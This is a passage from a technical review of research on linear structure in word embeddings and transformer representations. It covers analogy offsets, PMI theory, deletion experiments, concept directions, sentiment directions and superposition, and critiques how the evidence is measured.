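For the pairs that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar compared each pair's surroundings with those of about 100 million other possible pairs. If {*man*, *queen*} paraphrased {*woman*, *king*}, it should rank near the top. The right pair's average rank was between 727,000th and 52 millionth, depending on the relation. In every relation, the errors from dependence between words were at least three times as large as the paraphrase errors. The size of the errors also varied little between relations, although the success rate of analogies varies greatly.

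The text was small for counting triples of words, so some of the apparent error must be noise. Allen and Hospedales had anticipated missing pairs and limited their argument to windows wide enough for the pairs to occur. This limit keeps the mathematics valid, but it doesn't explain how word2vec does well with a narrow window and little text. If *woman* and *king* never occur in the same window, word2vec can't be learning from the words that surround the pair. The simpler argument from ratios avoids this problem because it depends only on the neighbours of each word separately.

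### Removing the pairs from the corpus

A more obvious explanation is that the model learns relations from sentences that contain both words, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested this by deleting such sentences and training word2vec again. They used about 2.4 billion words of web text and made separate versions for each relation:

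- **Pairs removed.** They deleted every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as *Madrid* and *Spain*.
- **All removed.** They deleted every sentence containing any two words from the relation's list, such as *Madrid* and *France*.

Deleting sentences also makes the words rarer. In two further versions, they therefore replaced each deleted sentence with two new ones, each containing one of the words. These are the percentages correct, with input words excluded:

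| Relation | Full text | Pairs removed | Pairs replaced | All removed | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, average of six relations | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Capitals in general | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| Family (male and female) | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| BATS, average of 20 relations | 18.3 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| People and occupations | 45.1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 34.9 |
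| Two-way opposites | 27.6 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 35.1 |

Most of the accuracy remained even after the harshest deletion. Accuracy on people and occupations fell from 45.1% to 12.0%, but recovered to 34.9% with replacement sentences, so much of the drop came from having less text about those words. Accuracy on opposites was higher without the shared sentences.

The argument from ratios predicts this. *Spain* is only one of thousands of neighbouring words that shape the vector for *Madrid*, and deleting it leaves the others in place. Sentences about embassies and governments still distinguish capitals from countries.

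Accuracy on capitals did fall by about a third. For *Australia* : *Canberra* :: *Spain* : ?, the two nearest words were now *Barcelona* and *Valencia*, which are also Spanish cities, and *Madrid* was only fifth. This suggests that sentences containing both a country and its capital matter more for matching the two than for capturing the general difference between countries and cities.

### Words as lists of attributes

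Korchinski and colleagues proposed a theory to explain why the offsets are parallel and why they survive deletion. They assume that each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as female or not and royal or not, and that each attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together by some factor, independently of the other attributes.

Suppose two words of the same gender occur together 1.5 times as often as chance and two of different genders 0.5 times. For royalty, let the factors be 1.8 and 0.2. *Queen* and *woman* share a gender but differ in royalty, so they occur together 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 times as often as chance. The whole table is:

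| Neighbour | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| woman | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| king | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| queen | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

If we use the columns as word vectors, *woman* minus *man* is (−1.8, 1.8, −0.2, 0.2) and *queen* minus *king* is (−0.2, 0.2, −1.8, 1.8). The cosine between these offsets is only 0.22. But within each row, the ratio of *woman* to *man* is the same as the ratio of *queen* to *king*, either 3 or 1/3. Taking logarithms turns these equal ratios into equal differences, so the two offsets become identical. The logarithm in PMI therefore makes the four words form a parallelogram. On Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues likewise solved more analogies with vectors built from the logarithms than with vectors built from the plain ratios.

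The theory also explains why short vectors can be enough to solve analogies. With d attributes there are 2^d possible words, but the PMI table has at most d + 1 independent directions. Eight attributes give 256 words, and in the simplest version of the model, vectors of eight numbers are sufficient to solve every analogy.

Deleting the pairs for one relation, such as every male word with its female counterpart, changes only 256 of the 65,536 cells in that table. All the other cells still reflect gender, so the main directions barely move. Korchinski and colleagues found that analogies in the model also still worked after they added random noise and removed 85% of the words. When they repeated the deletion experiment on the Wikipedia counts, accuracy dropped only a little.

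Real words are less orderly than the theory assumes. Some, like *bank*, have several meanings, and many attributes form hierarchies instead of varying independently. The theory predicts exactly parallel offsets, but the average cosine between inflection offsets in word2vec is about 0.3, so any realistic version must include a lot of noise.

### What short vectors keep

Knowing that word2vec would reproduce the PMI table if it could doesn't tell us what it learns when its vectors are too short. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked this out for a close approximation of word2vec. They replaced its training objective with a simpler polynomial, used one vector per word instead of two, and chose convenient weights for the word pairs. Training then amounts to finding the best short-vector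 approximation of a different table, with the entries

M(i, j) = ( P(i, j) − P(i) P(j) ) / ( ½ ( P(i, j) + P(i) P(j) ) )

This is close to PMI when two words occur together about as often as chance. For two words that never occur together, PMI is minus infinity, while M is −2. A method that minimises squared errors on the PMI table wastes most of its effort on such rare pairs. Karkada and colleagues compared the alternatives on Wikipedia, with 200 numbers per word:

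| Vectors | Google test set |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| The approximation of word2vec | 65.1% |
| Best fit to M | 66.3% |
| Best fit to PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Best fit to PMI | 8.4% |

The short vectors that fit the PMI table most closely fail almost completely at analogies. Saying that word2vec factorises the table is therefore misleading if readers take it to mean that word2vec finds those vectors.

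When its vectors start very small, the approximate model learns one direction at a time, beginning with the one that accounts for the largest share of M. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. The average offset for the relation between *went* and *going* combined several early directions, many of them related to history or change over time. No single direction corresponded to a relation of this kind.

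Karkada and colleagues found that the offsets in a relation behave like one shared vector plus random noise. If the noise in each offset is perpendicular to the shared vector and to the noise in the other offsets, the cosine between two offsets equals the fraction of their squared length that comes from the shared vector. A cosine of 0.3 would then mean that 30% of the squared length comes from the shared vector and 70% from noise particular to each pair. As the model learns more directions, it first captures more of the shared vector and later adds mostly noise.

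Analogy scores can stay high even then. Longer vectors spread the words further apart, so *Japan* + *Paris* − *France* may be further from *Tokyo* but still closer to it than to any other word.

### Months in a circle

The same statistics can also produce curves. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied words that lie along a continuum, such as months, years and places. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that a word embedding trained on such counts places the months in a loop, which looks like a circle in its two main directions. Real word vectors and the internal vectors of large language models matched the prediction well.

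When months lie on a circle, the step from one month to the next changes direction. The step from April to May points the opposite way to the step from October to November, so no single offset fits both. Years lie on an open curve with ripples, but a linear readout can still recover the year from a word's position, and it becomes more accurate as it uses more of the vector's main directions. So in real embeddings, as in the invented examples, a linear readout can work even when the offsets aren't parallel.

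The circle also survives when every count of two months occurring together is deleted. Many other words are seasonal, such as *ski* and *beach*, and a handful of these were enough to recover the order of the months. Words with no season, such as the numbers from *one* to *seventeen*, were not enough to recover it. The same mechanism preserves gender and capitals in the deletion experiments.

### From neighbours to the next word

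Modern language models predict the next word from all the text before it, but their last step resembles word2vec. The model compares its hidden state h, the vector it has computed for the text so far, with an output vector for each word. The probability of a word is proportional to e raised to the dot product of the two. For any text, this gives

h · (queen − king) = log( P(queen | text) / P(king | text) )

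where *queen* and *king* now stand for output vectors. This is the earlier formula with a whole text in place of one neighbour. If every text changed the odds of *queen* against *king* by the same factor as the odds of *woman* against *man*, the two offsets would again be the same, apart from any part that no hidden state can detect. A text about Freddie Mercury breaks the rule just as the single word did.

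*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) develops the connection with word2vec and describes concepts as principal components of the training statistics. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues made a related argument in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024). In their simplified model, hidden yes-or-no concepts determine both the text and the next word. They argue that the next-word objective favours linear representations only in combination with gradient descent, the step-by-step method of adjusting a network's weights. Gradient descent tends towards some solutions over others that predict equally well. Their argument covers the hidden states and output vectors that the model combines in its last step, but not how earlier layers represent concepts.

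## Do word-pair offsets exist in transformer models?

Word2vec analogies use one vector for each word, but transformers, the networks behind current language models, have several vectors that could represent *king*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an input vector for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms each position separately. The model adds the results to the existing vector at each position, so every position gets a new hidden state at every layer. To predict the next token, the model compares the last hidden state with an output vector for each possible token.

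In a transformer, "the vector for *king*" can mean its input vector, its output vector, or the hidden state at any layer after any text that ends in *king*. The input and output vectors are fixed, much like a static embedding. Fournier and colleagues found fairly consistent inflection offsets in BERT, but they measured only its input vectors. Hidden states depend on context. The hidden state for *queen* can differ between a text about Freddie Mercury and one about monarchs, so the word's use as a band name need not distort every analogy about royalty. But the offset between two hidden states may also change with the text.

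### Word pairs among the output vectors

Park and colleagues studied the output vectors of Meta's LLaMA-2 language models. They define a concept by word pairs that differ only in that concept, such as *king* and *queen* for gender. The concept has a direction g if the offset of every such pair is a positive multiple of g. The offsets must point the same way but may differ in length, which is a little less strict than requiring the pairs to form parallelograms.

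The paper derives a linear readout from this definition. As shown earlier, the dot product of the last hidden state h with *queen* minus *king* gives the log-odds of *queen* over *king*. If that offset is α times g, the log-odds are α (h · g), where the positive number α depends on the pair but the weights g are the same for all pairs. These weights also avoid correlations that a trained probe might pick up. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for gender might learn to treat French as a sign of a male subject, whereas g comes only from pairs that differ in gender.

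Steering requires a different vector. Here are four invented output vectors, including the French words for *king* and *queen*:

| Word | Output vector |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) |
| roi | (0.6, 0.8) |
| reine | (1.6, 0.8) |

Both gender offsets are (1, 0) and both language offsets are (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the log-odds of *queen* against *king* by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of *roi* against *king* by 0.6, which makes the model more likely to write in French. Adding (0.8, −0.6) instead raises the log-odds of *queen* against *king* by 0.8 and doesn't affect the choice of language. So the vector that changes only gender is (0.8, −0.6), not the gender offset.

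Park and colleagues prove this in general for concepts that can vary independently, as gender and language can. A vector that steers one concept without changing the others must have a positive dot product with that concept's output direction and be at right angles to the other concepts' output directions.

They then remove the mismatch by changing coordinates. As with word2vec's two sets of vectors, we can transform the output vectors and make a matching change to the hidden states without affecting any prediction. In the example, one such transformation keeps (1, 0) fixed and moves (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). The matching change turns the steering vector into (0.8, 0), so it now points the same way as the gender offset. Park and colleagues call the dot product in such coordinates a causal inner product. It puts the directions of freely varying concepts at right angles, and the offset, the readout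 and the steering vector share one direction.

To estimate it, they assumed that knowing a random vocabulary word is French barely helps us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. They could then compute suitable coordinates from the output vectors alone by whitening them, stretching and squeezing the space until the vectors vary equally in all directions.

Lee and colleagues report that Park's group found consistent directions in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 for gender, translation, plurals and other changes of word form, and countries and their capitals, but not for parts and wholes. This resembles the pattern in static embeddings, where lexicographic relations had almost no pairing consistency. A possible reason is that the difference between a wheel and a car is unlike the difference between a page and a book.

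The definition compares offsets directly, without searching for an answer, so there are no input words to exclude. But as in static embeddings, the offsets for capitals could be roughly parallel even if the pairs were mismatched.

### Right angles are easy to find

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenge the use of right angles as evidence. They got similar results from random data. They mainly dispute a follow-up paper by Park's group on hierarchies such as mammals and animals, but also the original paper.

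Because this LLaMA-2 model uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. We would therefore expect the gender and language directions to be almost at right angles even if the two concepts had nothing to do with how the model organises its vectors. Whitening adds to the problem because it makes almost all directions nearly orthogonal.

Golechha and colleagues also object that the definition would allow an inner product that is zero for any two different vectors. No inner product can do that, because the product of a nonzero vector with twice itself is not zero. But the objection still holds in practice, because we learn little from right angles between separable concepts if nearly all pairs of concepts have them.

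The objection doesn't apply to the consistency of offsets within a concept. Random offsets would also be nearly at right angles to one another, so high dimensionality makes offsets such as *queen* minus *king* and *woman* minus *man* less likely to line up by chance. Park's theorems don't depend on the orthogonality experiments either. The objection only removes one reason to believe that whitening reveals the meaningful geometry of the space.

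### Additions inside the network

A transformer uses output vectors only at the last step, but it adds vectors to its hidden states in every layer, and these additions could also work like offsets. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2024), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied the additions made by the feed-forward networks. According to a summary in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025), they found that a single vector acts as a "get the capital" function. Combining it with *Poland* or *China* makes the model produce the correct capital.

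Adding the vector changes the model's answer, so this result goes further than a parallelogram between stored vectors. But the same vector works for both Poland and China, so it can't contain the difference between Warsaw and Beijing. That information must come from the hidden state for the country or from later layers. The average offset from countries to capitals had the same limit in static embeddings. The model can predict any word in its vocabulary, including the input word *Poland*, and the summary mentions no rule against that answer.

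*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) looks for such arithmetic in six language models. The tasks include antonyms, capitals, English-to-French translation, and matching athletes to their sports. In three selected dimensions of one layer, the hidden states for the question words, the answers and the separators between them form distinct clusters. The test measures grouping and doesn't search for an answer word, so it needs no rule excluding the input words. The clusters are consistent with the model shifting a vector from the region of questions to the region of answers, but they can't show on their own that the shift takes each question to its own answer.

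### A linear map can do more than an offset

Some researchers ask for less than a shared offset. They look for a matrix W and a vector b that turn the hidden state of a subject, such as *France*, into that of the related object, such as *Paris*:

h_object = W h_subject + b

A shared offset is the special case in which W leaves its input unchanged and b is the offset. A general W can also stretch, rotate, flip or discard parts of the input, so it can fit relations that no single offset can. Suppose *hot* is (0.5, 0.2) and *cold* is (−0.5, 0.2). The offset from *hot* to *cold* is (−1, 0) and the offset from *cold* to *hot* is (1, 0), so no single offset maps each word to the other, but a matrix that flips the sign of the first number does.

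The same freedom helps when many words share an answer. If *snow* is (−0.3, 0.9), *sugar* is (0.7, 0.9) and *white* is (0, 0.9), the two offsets to *white* point in opposite directions. A matrix that sets the first number to zero maps both words to *white*.

That flexibility makes a good fit weaker evidence. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, an offset has 4,096 values to fit, and the matrix W adds nearly 17 million more. As with probes, only success on pairs left out of the fit counts as evidence.

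Hernandez and colleagues (2024) found that linear maps capture some relations well, such as country to capital, and others poorly, such as company to chief executive. Lee and colleagues, who summarise the study, note that the model had learned both relations well. So a language model can store the facts of a relation in a form that no single linear map can decode.

A later study by Merullo and colleagues (2025) suggests that the two cases differ in how often subjects and objects occur together in the training data. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, they used linear maps to predict the object's hidden state at the last layer from the subject's hidden state at an intermediate layer. The maps tended to work when subjects and objects often occurred together, and to fail when they rarely did.

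This is a correlation, and Lee and colleagues leave the question of cause open. Company–chief executive pairs differ from country–capital pairs in ways other than frequency, such as that chief executives change every few years and may have common surnames. Chiang and colleagues could test the cause directly in word2vec by deleting sentences that contained both words of a pair. The equivalent test for a transformer would be to retrain it on text with fewer such sentences.

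In their summary, Lee and colleagues don't say whether the subject could count as an answer in these two studies. This matters less than it does for 3CosAdd, because W can remove whatever makes the result resemble the subject.

### Separating meaning from spelling

The most direct repeat of the 2013 test on hidden states is *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, by Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025). They used Llama-2-7b, which is the same size as the model for which Park's group reported consistent output directions. They suspected that simple arithmetic on its hidden states would work poorly because a hidden state holds much besides meaning. The hidden state for *boat*, for example, may also reflect that the word is lower-case, starts with *b* and looks like *coat*.

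A small example shows how this could hide a shared offset. Suppose the hidden states of *France* and *Paris* differ by (1, 0.9), and those of *Japan* and *Tokyo* by (1, −0.9), where the second number reflects spelling. The cosine between these offsets is only 0.10, but they are identical if we drop the second number.

Feucht and colleagues used the model's attention heads to decide what to drop. They had previously identified two kinds of head that copy from earlier in a text. Concept induction heads copy a word's meaning, and token induction heads copy its exact form. Each head has a matrix that determines what it takes from a hidden state and adds elsewhere. They summed the matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads into one matrix, L, and those of the 80 strongest token heads into another.

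The test then ran as follows. They put the same phrase before every word in a relation, such as "She travelled to" before countries and capitals. They took the hidden state at the word's last token and multiplied it by L. For *Athens*, *Greece*, *China* and *Beijing*, they computed

L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China)

and checked whether L(Beijing) was the nearest vector. In their main comparison, accuracy was 47% with the raw hidden states and 80% after multiplying by the concept matrix.

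This test was stricter than the 2013 one because it allowed the input words as answers, and Feucht and colleagues report that wrong answers were often input words. But it was also easier, because it searched only the words in one relation. The Google list of well-known capitals has 23 pairs, so there were only 46 candidates, while Mikolov's group searched tens of thousands of words. Because of this smaller search, the 47% isn't comparable with the 19.4% that Schluter measured for GloVe with the input words allowed.

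The concept matrix did best on capitals and family words, and the token matrix did best on changes of spelling such as *code* to *coding*. Either matrix worked for plural nouns, but only the token matrix worked for third-person verb forms such as *search* to *searches*. On capitals, arithmetic with the concept matrix was as accurate as the model's own answers after five examples. The concept matrix did worse on some relations that look simpler, including present participles. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, a matrix made from all the attention heads did at least as well as the concept or token matrix.

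Nobody fitted these matrices to analogies, which makes the result more convincing than it would be for a trained W. The heads came from an experiment about copying text, and the sum of all heads did worse on most relations. However, Feucht and colleagues also chose the model layer, and accuracy depends on that choice. The term "subspace" is loose too, because neither matrix discards any dimension completely. But keeping only the 256 strongest of each matrix's 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy, so in effect the arithmetic needs only a small part of the space.

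Accuracy also depended on context. Without the phrase "You will have to pay in", accuracy on currencies was much lower, perhaps because a word like *real* isn't recognisable as money on its own. But accuracy on the well-known capitals and the nationality adjectives was slightly better with no phrase.

The grammatical results need to be interpreted differently from those of 2013. The reply to the *zooping* objection of Petersen and colleagues was that word2vec has no access to spelling, but this reply is weaker for a transformer. If the model splits *dancing* into pieces, the hidden state at its last token may be the one for the ending *-ing*. The offset from *code* to *coding* may then parallel the one from *dance* to *dancing* because both words end in the same letters.

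### Offsets between whole sentences

A hidden state can also represent a whole sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested analogies between sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef." For three large language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B), they used the hidden state at the full stop. They also tested three models designed to produce one vector per text.

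They hypothesize that a sentence's vector is a sum of parts, one for each slot, and that each part depends on the slot and the word that fills it. Replacing *actor* with *linguist* as the subject would then add the same vector whatever the verb and object are, because the other parts stay the same. A fitted sum of this kind accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the text-embedding models' vectors and more than 60% in the language models'.

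In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, the offsets for matching changes of subject had an average cosine of 0.89. That is far above the 0.30 for inflections in word2vec, but the two figures measure different things. The ModernBERT offsets come from swapping the same two words in different sentences, whereas word pairs such as *king* : *queen* and *man* : *woman* share only a relation. Zhang and McCoy's result shows that the surrounding sentence barely changes the effect of a swap. In their analogy search, they kept the input sentences as possible answers, citing the earlier criticism of excluding them.

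Straight offsets may not suit vectors that all have length 1, because such vectors lie on a sphere and a straight step usually leaves it. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) therefore describes a change of meaning as a movement along the sphere's surface. Similarly, "travel 1,000 kilometres north" is the same instruction in Nairobi and Oslo, although the straight lines through the Earth from start to finish would point in different directions.

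The method takes pairs of sentences, for instance a statement and its negation. It rotates the sphere so that each statement lands on a fixed reference point, then records the direction and distance from there to the negation. The average of these directions and distances is the general rule for negation. To apply the rule to a new statement, the method rotates the average back to where that statement lies and moves along the sphere by that distance in that direction.

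Freenor and Alvarez tried this on negation, conditionals and politeness in seven languages, with three embedding models. They scored it by the cosine between the predicted vector and the true one, and compared it with two other methods:

| Method | English grammar pairs | English meaning pairs | From one language to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement along the sphere | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
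| Average difference | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| One rotation for the whole space | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

They read this as support for curved methods over linear ones, but I don't think the comparison shows that. The method that fails between languages is itself a rotation. The average difference does as well as their method, but they adapted it to the sphere too, so the table has no ordinary straight offset to compare against.

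The scores also need a baseline. The test didn't involve searching for an answer, so the question of excluding input words doesn't arise, but similarity between the original sentence and its target can still inflate the scores. "The door is open" and "The door is not open" share most of their words and may have a high cosine before anyone applies a rule. A score of 0.8 is informative only when compared with the cosine between the original sentence and its target.

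### A small transformer that learns an offset

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, observed how an offset forms during training, which none of the studies above shows. They used a transformer with one layer, one attention head and vectors of 128 numbers, and trained it on facts about 20 invented entities in two groups of ten. Each entity in the first group has a partner in the second, and partners have the same relations to the other members of their own groups. A special token, f, stands for "the partner of". Given an entity and f, the model has to name the partner, including for pairs it never saw in training.

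The model first memorised its training facts, then learned to chain two facts together, and only later found partners for new entities. When that happened, the attention head was copying the entity's vector to the position of f, where the model adds it to the vector for f. The sum was close to the vector for the partner:

partner ≈ entity + f

Minegishi and colleagues measured the cosine between f and the offset from entity to partner, and found that it rose with accuracy. This offset runs from the entity's input vector to the partner's output vector, so it connects two different tables. They scored the probability the model gave to the correct partner, without searching for the nearest word or excluding any answers.

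Training did not always produce offsets. With only 100 kinds of relation in the data, the model never learned to find new partners. Vectors of 64 numbers almost never worked, and learning was harder with vectors of 512 than with 128 or 256. By default, the test also held out only a tenth of the ten partner facts, so each run tried very few new pairs. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to solve analogies by adding one vector, in a setting with a dedicated token that favors this solution.

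To get evidence from real language models, Minegishi and colleagues gave two Gemma 2 models prompts with the same structure, using symbols that had no prior meaning. In the later layers, the hidden states of partners moved closer together, while the correct answer became more probable. Llama models behaved similarly. But this measures only the distance between partners, and their offsets could still point in different directions. The researchers acknowledge that much of their evidence is correlational.

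### What a claim about linearity has to specify

Even for a single model and relation, the answer depends on which vectors are compared and how. LLaMA-2's output vectors have consistent offsets between countries and their capitals. In its hidden states, the parallelogram method works much better after a matrix filters out spelling information, and its success varies with the layer and with the words before the country's name.

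Lee and colleagues conclude that the question "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not well defined. In their proposed definition, a model M represents a feature linearly at a location l, over a set of test data D, if there are some W and b for which the average error of

W h + b

as a prediction of the feature stays below a stated tolerance. Whether the model uses what W and b recover is a second claim, which needs an intervention. Unlike the weak version of the hypothesis, a claim stated this way is easy to refute.

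How researchers define a feature can determine whether a linear probe detects it. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead distinguished the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's.

The definition covers everything from probes to the linear maps of Hernandez's group, but it doesn't require parallel offsets. A relation that needs a sign flip or a rotation would still count as linearly represented. The original word-vector idea, that pairs sharing a relation have parallel offsets, is therefore one of the stricter claims about linear representation.

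The proofs by Park's group and the theory of Jiang and colleagues cover only the last layer, but experiments mostly find the clearest linear readouts and the most effective interventions in the middle layers. Several of the known non-linear representations are also in the last layer. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this mismatch as an open problem.

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim that concepts are linear directions must specify which changes of coordinates count as mere redescription, as well as the model, location, feature and dataset. They see the hypothesis as a family of such claims, two of which support each other only if they concern the same kind of object and allow the same changes of coordinates.

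An attention head compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at others by taking dot products. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and making the compensating change to the keys leaves the model's computation unchanged, but it can completely change the cosines between queries. A cosine of 0.8 between offsets of query vectors would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of how to write down the model. This transformation doesn't change the hidden states, so it gives no reason to distrust angles measured there.

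Exactly equal offsets would stay equal after any such change, as they did in the invented table of *king* and *queen*. But if two offsets are only roughly parallel, with a cosine of 0.3 for example, a suitable change can give them any cosine between −1 and 1.

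## Do transformers use a sentiment direction?

The 2017 sentiment unit was part of a recurrent network trained only on product reviews. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues searched the hidden states of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers trained on general text, for a sentiment direction rather than a single unit. They then tested whether the models use that direction.

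They wrote short film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb were either both positive or both negative, so a model should continue with a word like *great* or *terrible*. They took the hidden states at the adjectives and computed a direction in five ways:

- **Mean difference:** the average positive hidden state minus the average negative one.
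- **Logistic regression:** the weights of a classifier trained on the labels.
- **K-means:** the difference between the centres of two clusters, found without labels.
- **Principal component analysis:** the direction of greatest variation, also found without labels.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS):** a direction trained so that changing the hidden state along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

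In the first layer of GPT-2 small, any two of these five directions had a cosine between 0.73 and 0.99. None had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues conclude that they all approximate a single direction. However, all five came from the same adjectives, which differed mainly in sentiment, so some agreement was likely.

Results on other text are better evidence. They ran GPT-2 small on web pages and picked out the 0.1% of tokens furthest towards each end of the direction. GPT-4 then judged each token's sentiment in context and agreed with the direction for 78% to 89% of them, depending on the method. (The researchers checked GPT-4's judgements only briefly.)

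A word's position along the sentiment direction also depends on context, which isn't possible with a static word vector. In "You never fail", the hidden state for *fail* begins on the negative side and moves to the positive side in later layers. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 negated phrases, and between 78% and 100% of the words switched sides by the tenth layer.

### Swapping and removing the sentiment component

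Researchers can test whether a model uses the direction with a technique called directional patching. They run the model on a positive text and a negative text, then replace the part of one hidden state that lies along the direction with the corresponding part of the other. Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. For example, if the direction is (0, 1) and the two hidden states are (0.7, 0.5) and (0.2, −0.4), the first becomes (0.7, −0.4).

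The table shows how often patching at each method's best layer reversed the prediction of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The template reviews contained new adjectives. The Stanford phrases came from real film reviews, and the researchers kept only those the model had classified correctly.

| Direction found by | Template reviews | Stanford phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
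| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component analysis | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All five directions work far better than a random one, but the four that weren't trained to change the output reverse fewer than one in five predictions on real phrases. Small differences in angle evidently matter a lot. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS could also succeed partly by pushing hidden states to values the model never normally produces. Allowing DAS two or three dimensions didn't help, and it reversed only 49.0% and 39.4% of the Stanford predictions, respectively.

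The sentiment direction captures only part of what GPT-2 small uses to complete the template reviews. Tigges and colleagues identified nine attention heads that the model uses for this task. Patching only the sentiment component in this circuit, at the adjective and verb, reversed 58.3% of the predictions, while patching all directions there reversed 97%.

They also removed the direction altogether from a larger Pythia model. They tested it on Stanford reviews that contained a comma and that it had classified correctly before the removal, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS component from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. On these reviews, most of the model's ability to judge sentiment depended on one direction.

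### Sentiment at the commas

When Tigges and colleagues removed the direction only at commas, accuracy still fell by 18 points, nearly half of the total loss. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have copied sentiment there from the words before it. Replacing the entire hidden state at each comma with an average one reduced accuracy by only slightly more, 19 points, which suggests that most of what the commas contributed to the task lay along the sentiment direction.

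They examined this further with stories about two people, one of whom loves parties while the other hates them. The model had to predict whether one of them would feel excited or nervous about an invitation. Patching the words before the commas reduced its preference for the right answer by 38%, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37%. (They kept the attention patterns fixed, so that the model couldn't respond by ignoring the commas.)

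The model relied more on punctuation when the preferences were further back in the text. In versions with a full stop after each preference, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. This rose to 1.15 times after the researchers inserted 22 irrelevant tokens. A transformer can attend to the original words, but it also makes summaries along the way, somewhat like the recurrent network's running estimate of sentiment.

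### How the direction compares with the 2017 unit

| | Sentiment unit | Sentiment direction |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | A classifier trained on labelled reviews, with a penalty that favours few units | Five methods applied to template reviews, two of them without labels |
| Form | One unit out of 4,096 | Weights spread over many coordinates |
| Reading it | Classifies 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly | Agrees with GPT-4 on 78–89% of the most extreme tokens |
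| Removing it | Costs a separate classifier at most 0.66 points | Costs the model 38 of its 50 points above chance |
| Changing it | A few printed samples became mostly positive or negative | Reverses up to 53.5% of predictions on real phrases |

The accuracies for reading sentiment aren't comparable, because one is for whole reviews and the other for single tokens. The removal results aren't comparable either. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from a classifier's input, whereas Tigges and colleagues removed the direction while the model was running and measured the model's own answers. Tigges and colleagues didn't train a new classifier afterwards, so the transformer may contain other information about sentiment that it doesn't use for this task.

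The evidence that changing the representation changes the output is much stronger for the sentiment direction, because the patching experiments have success rates and random controls. Tigges and colleagues also altered generated text by starting from an enthusiastic review and adding larger and larger negative multiples of the direction. The continuations became increasingly negative but remained fairly coherent.

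### Why a direction rarely coincides with one neuron

The sentiment directions were spread across many coordinates. Tigges and colleagues expected this because the individual coordinates of a transformer's main hidden states have no special significance, as in a word embedding. Each hidden state in GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, so a random direction typically has a weight of about 0.04 on any one of them.

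A transformer's feed-forward networks have neurons that a concept could align with, but many of these neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this with superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions.

"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated superposition by training small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

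The five features, labelled A to E in order around the pentagon, each have a direction of length 1. If only A is present, the dot products with the five directions are 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative values to zero leaves only A. But if A and C are both present, the sum of their directions points exactly towards B, which is absent. The dot product is 0.62 for B and only 0.19 for A and C, so the same steps wrongly leave only B.

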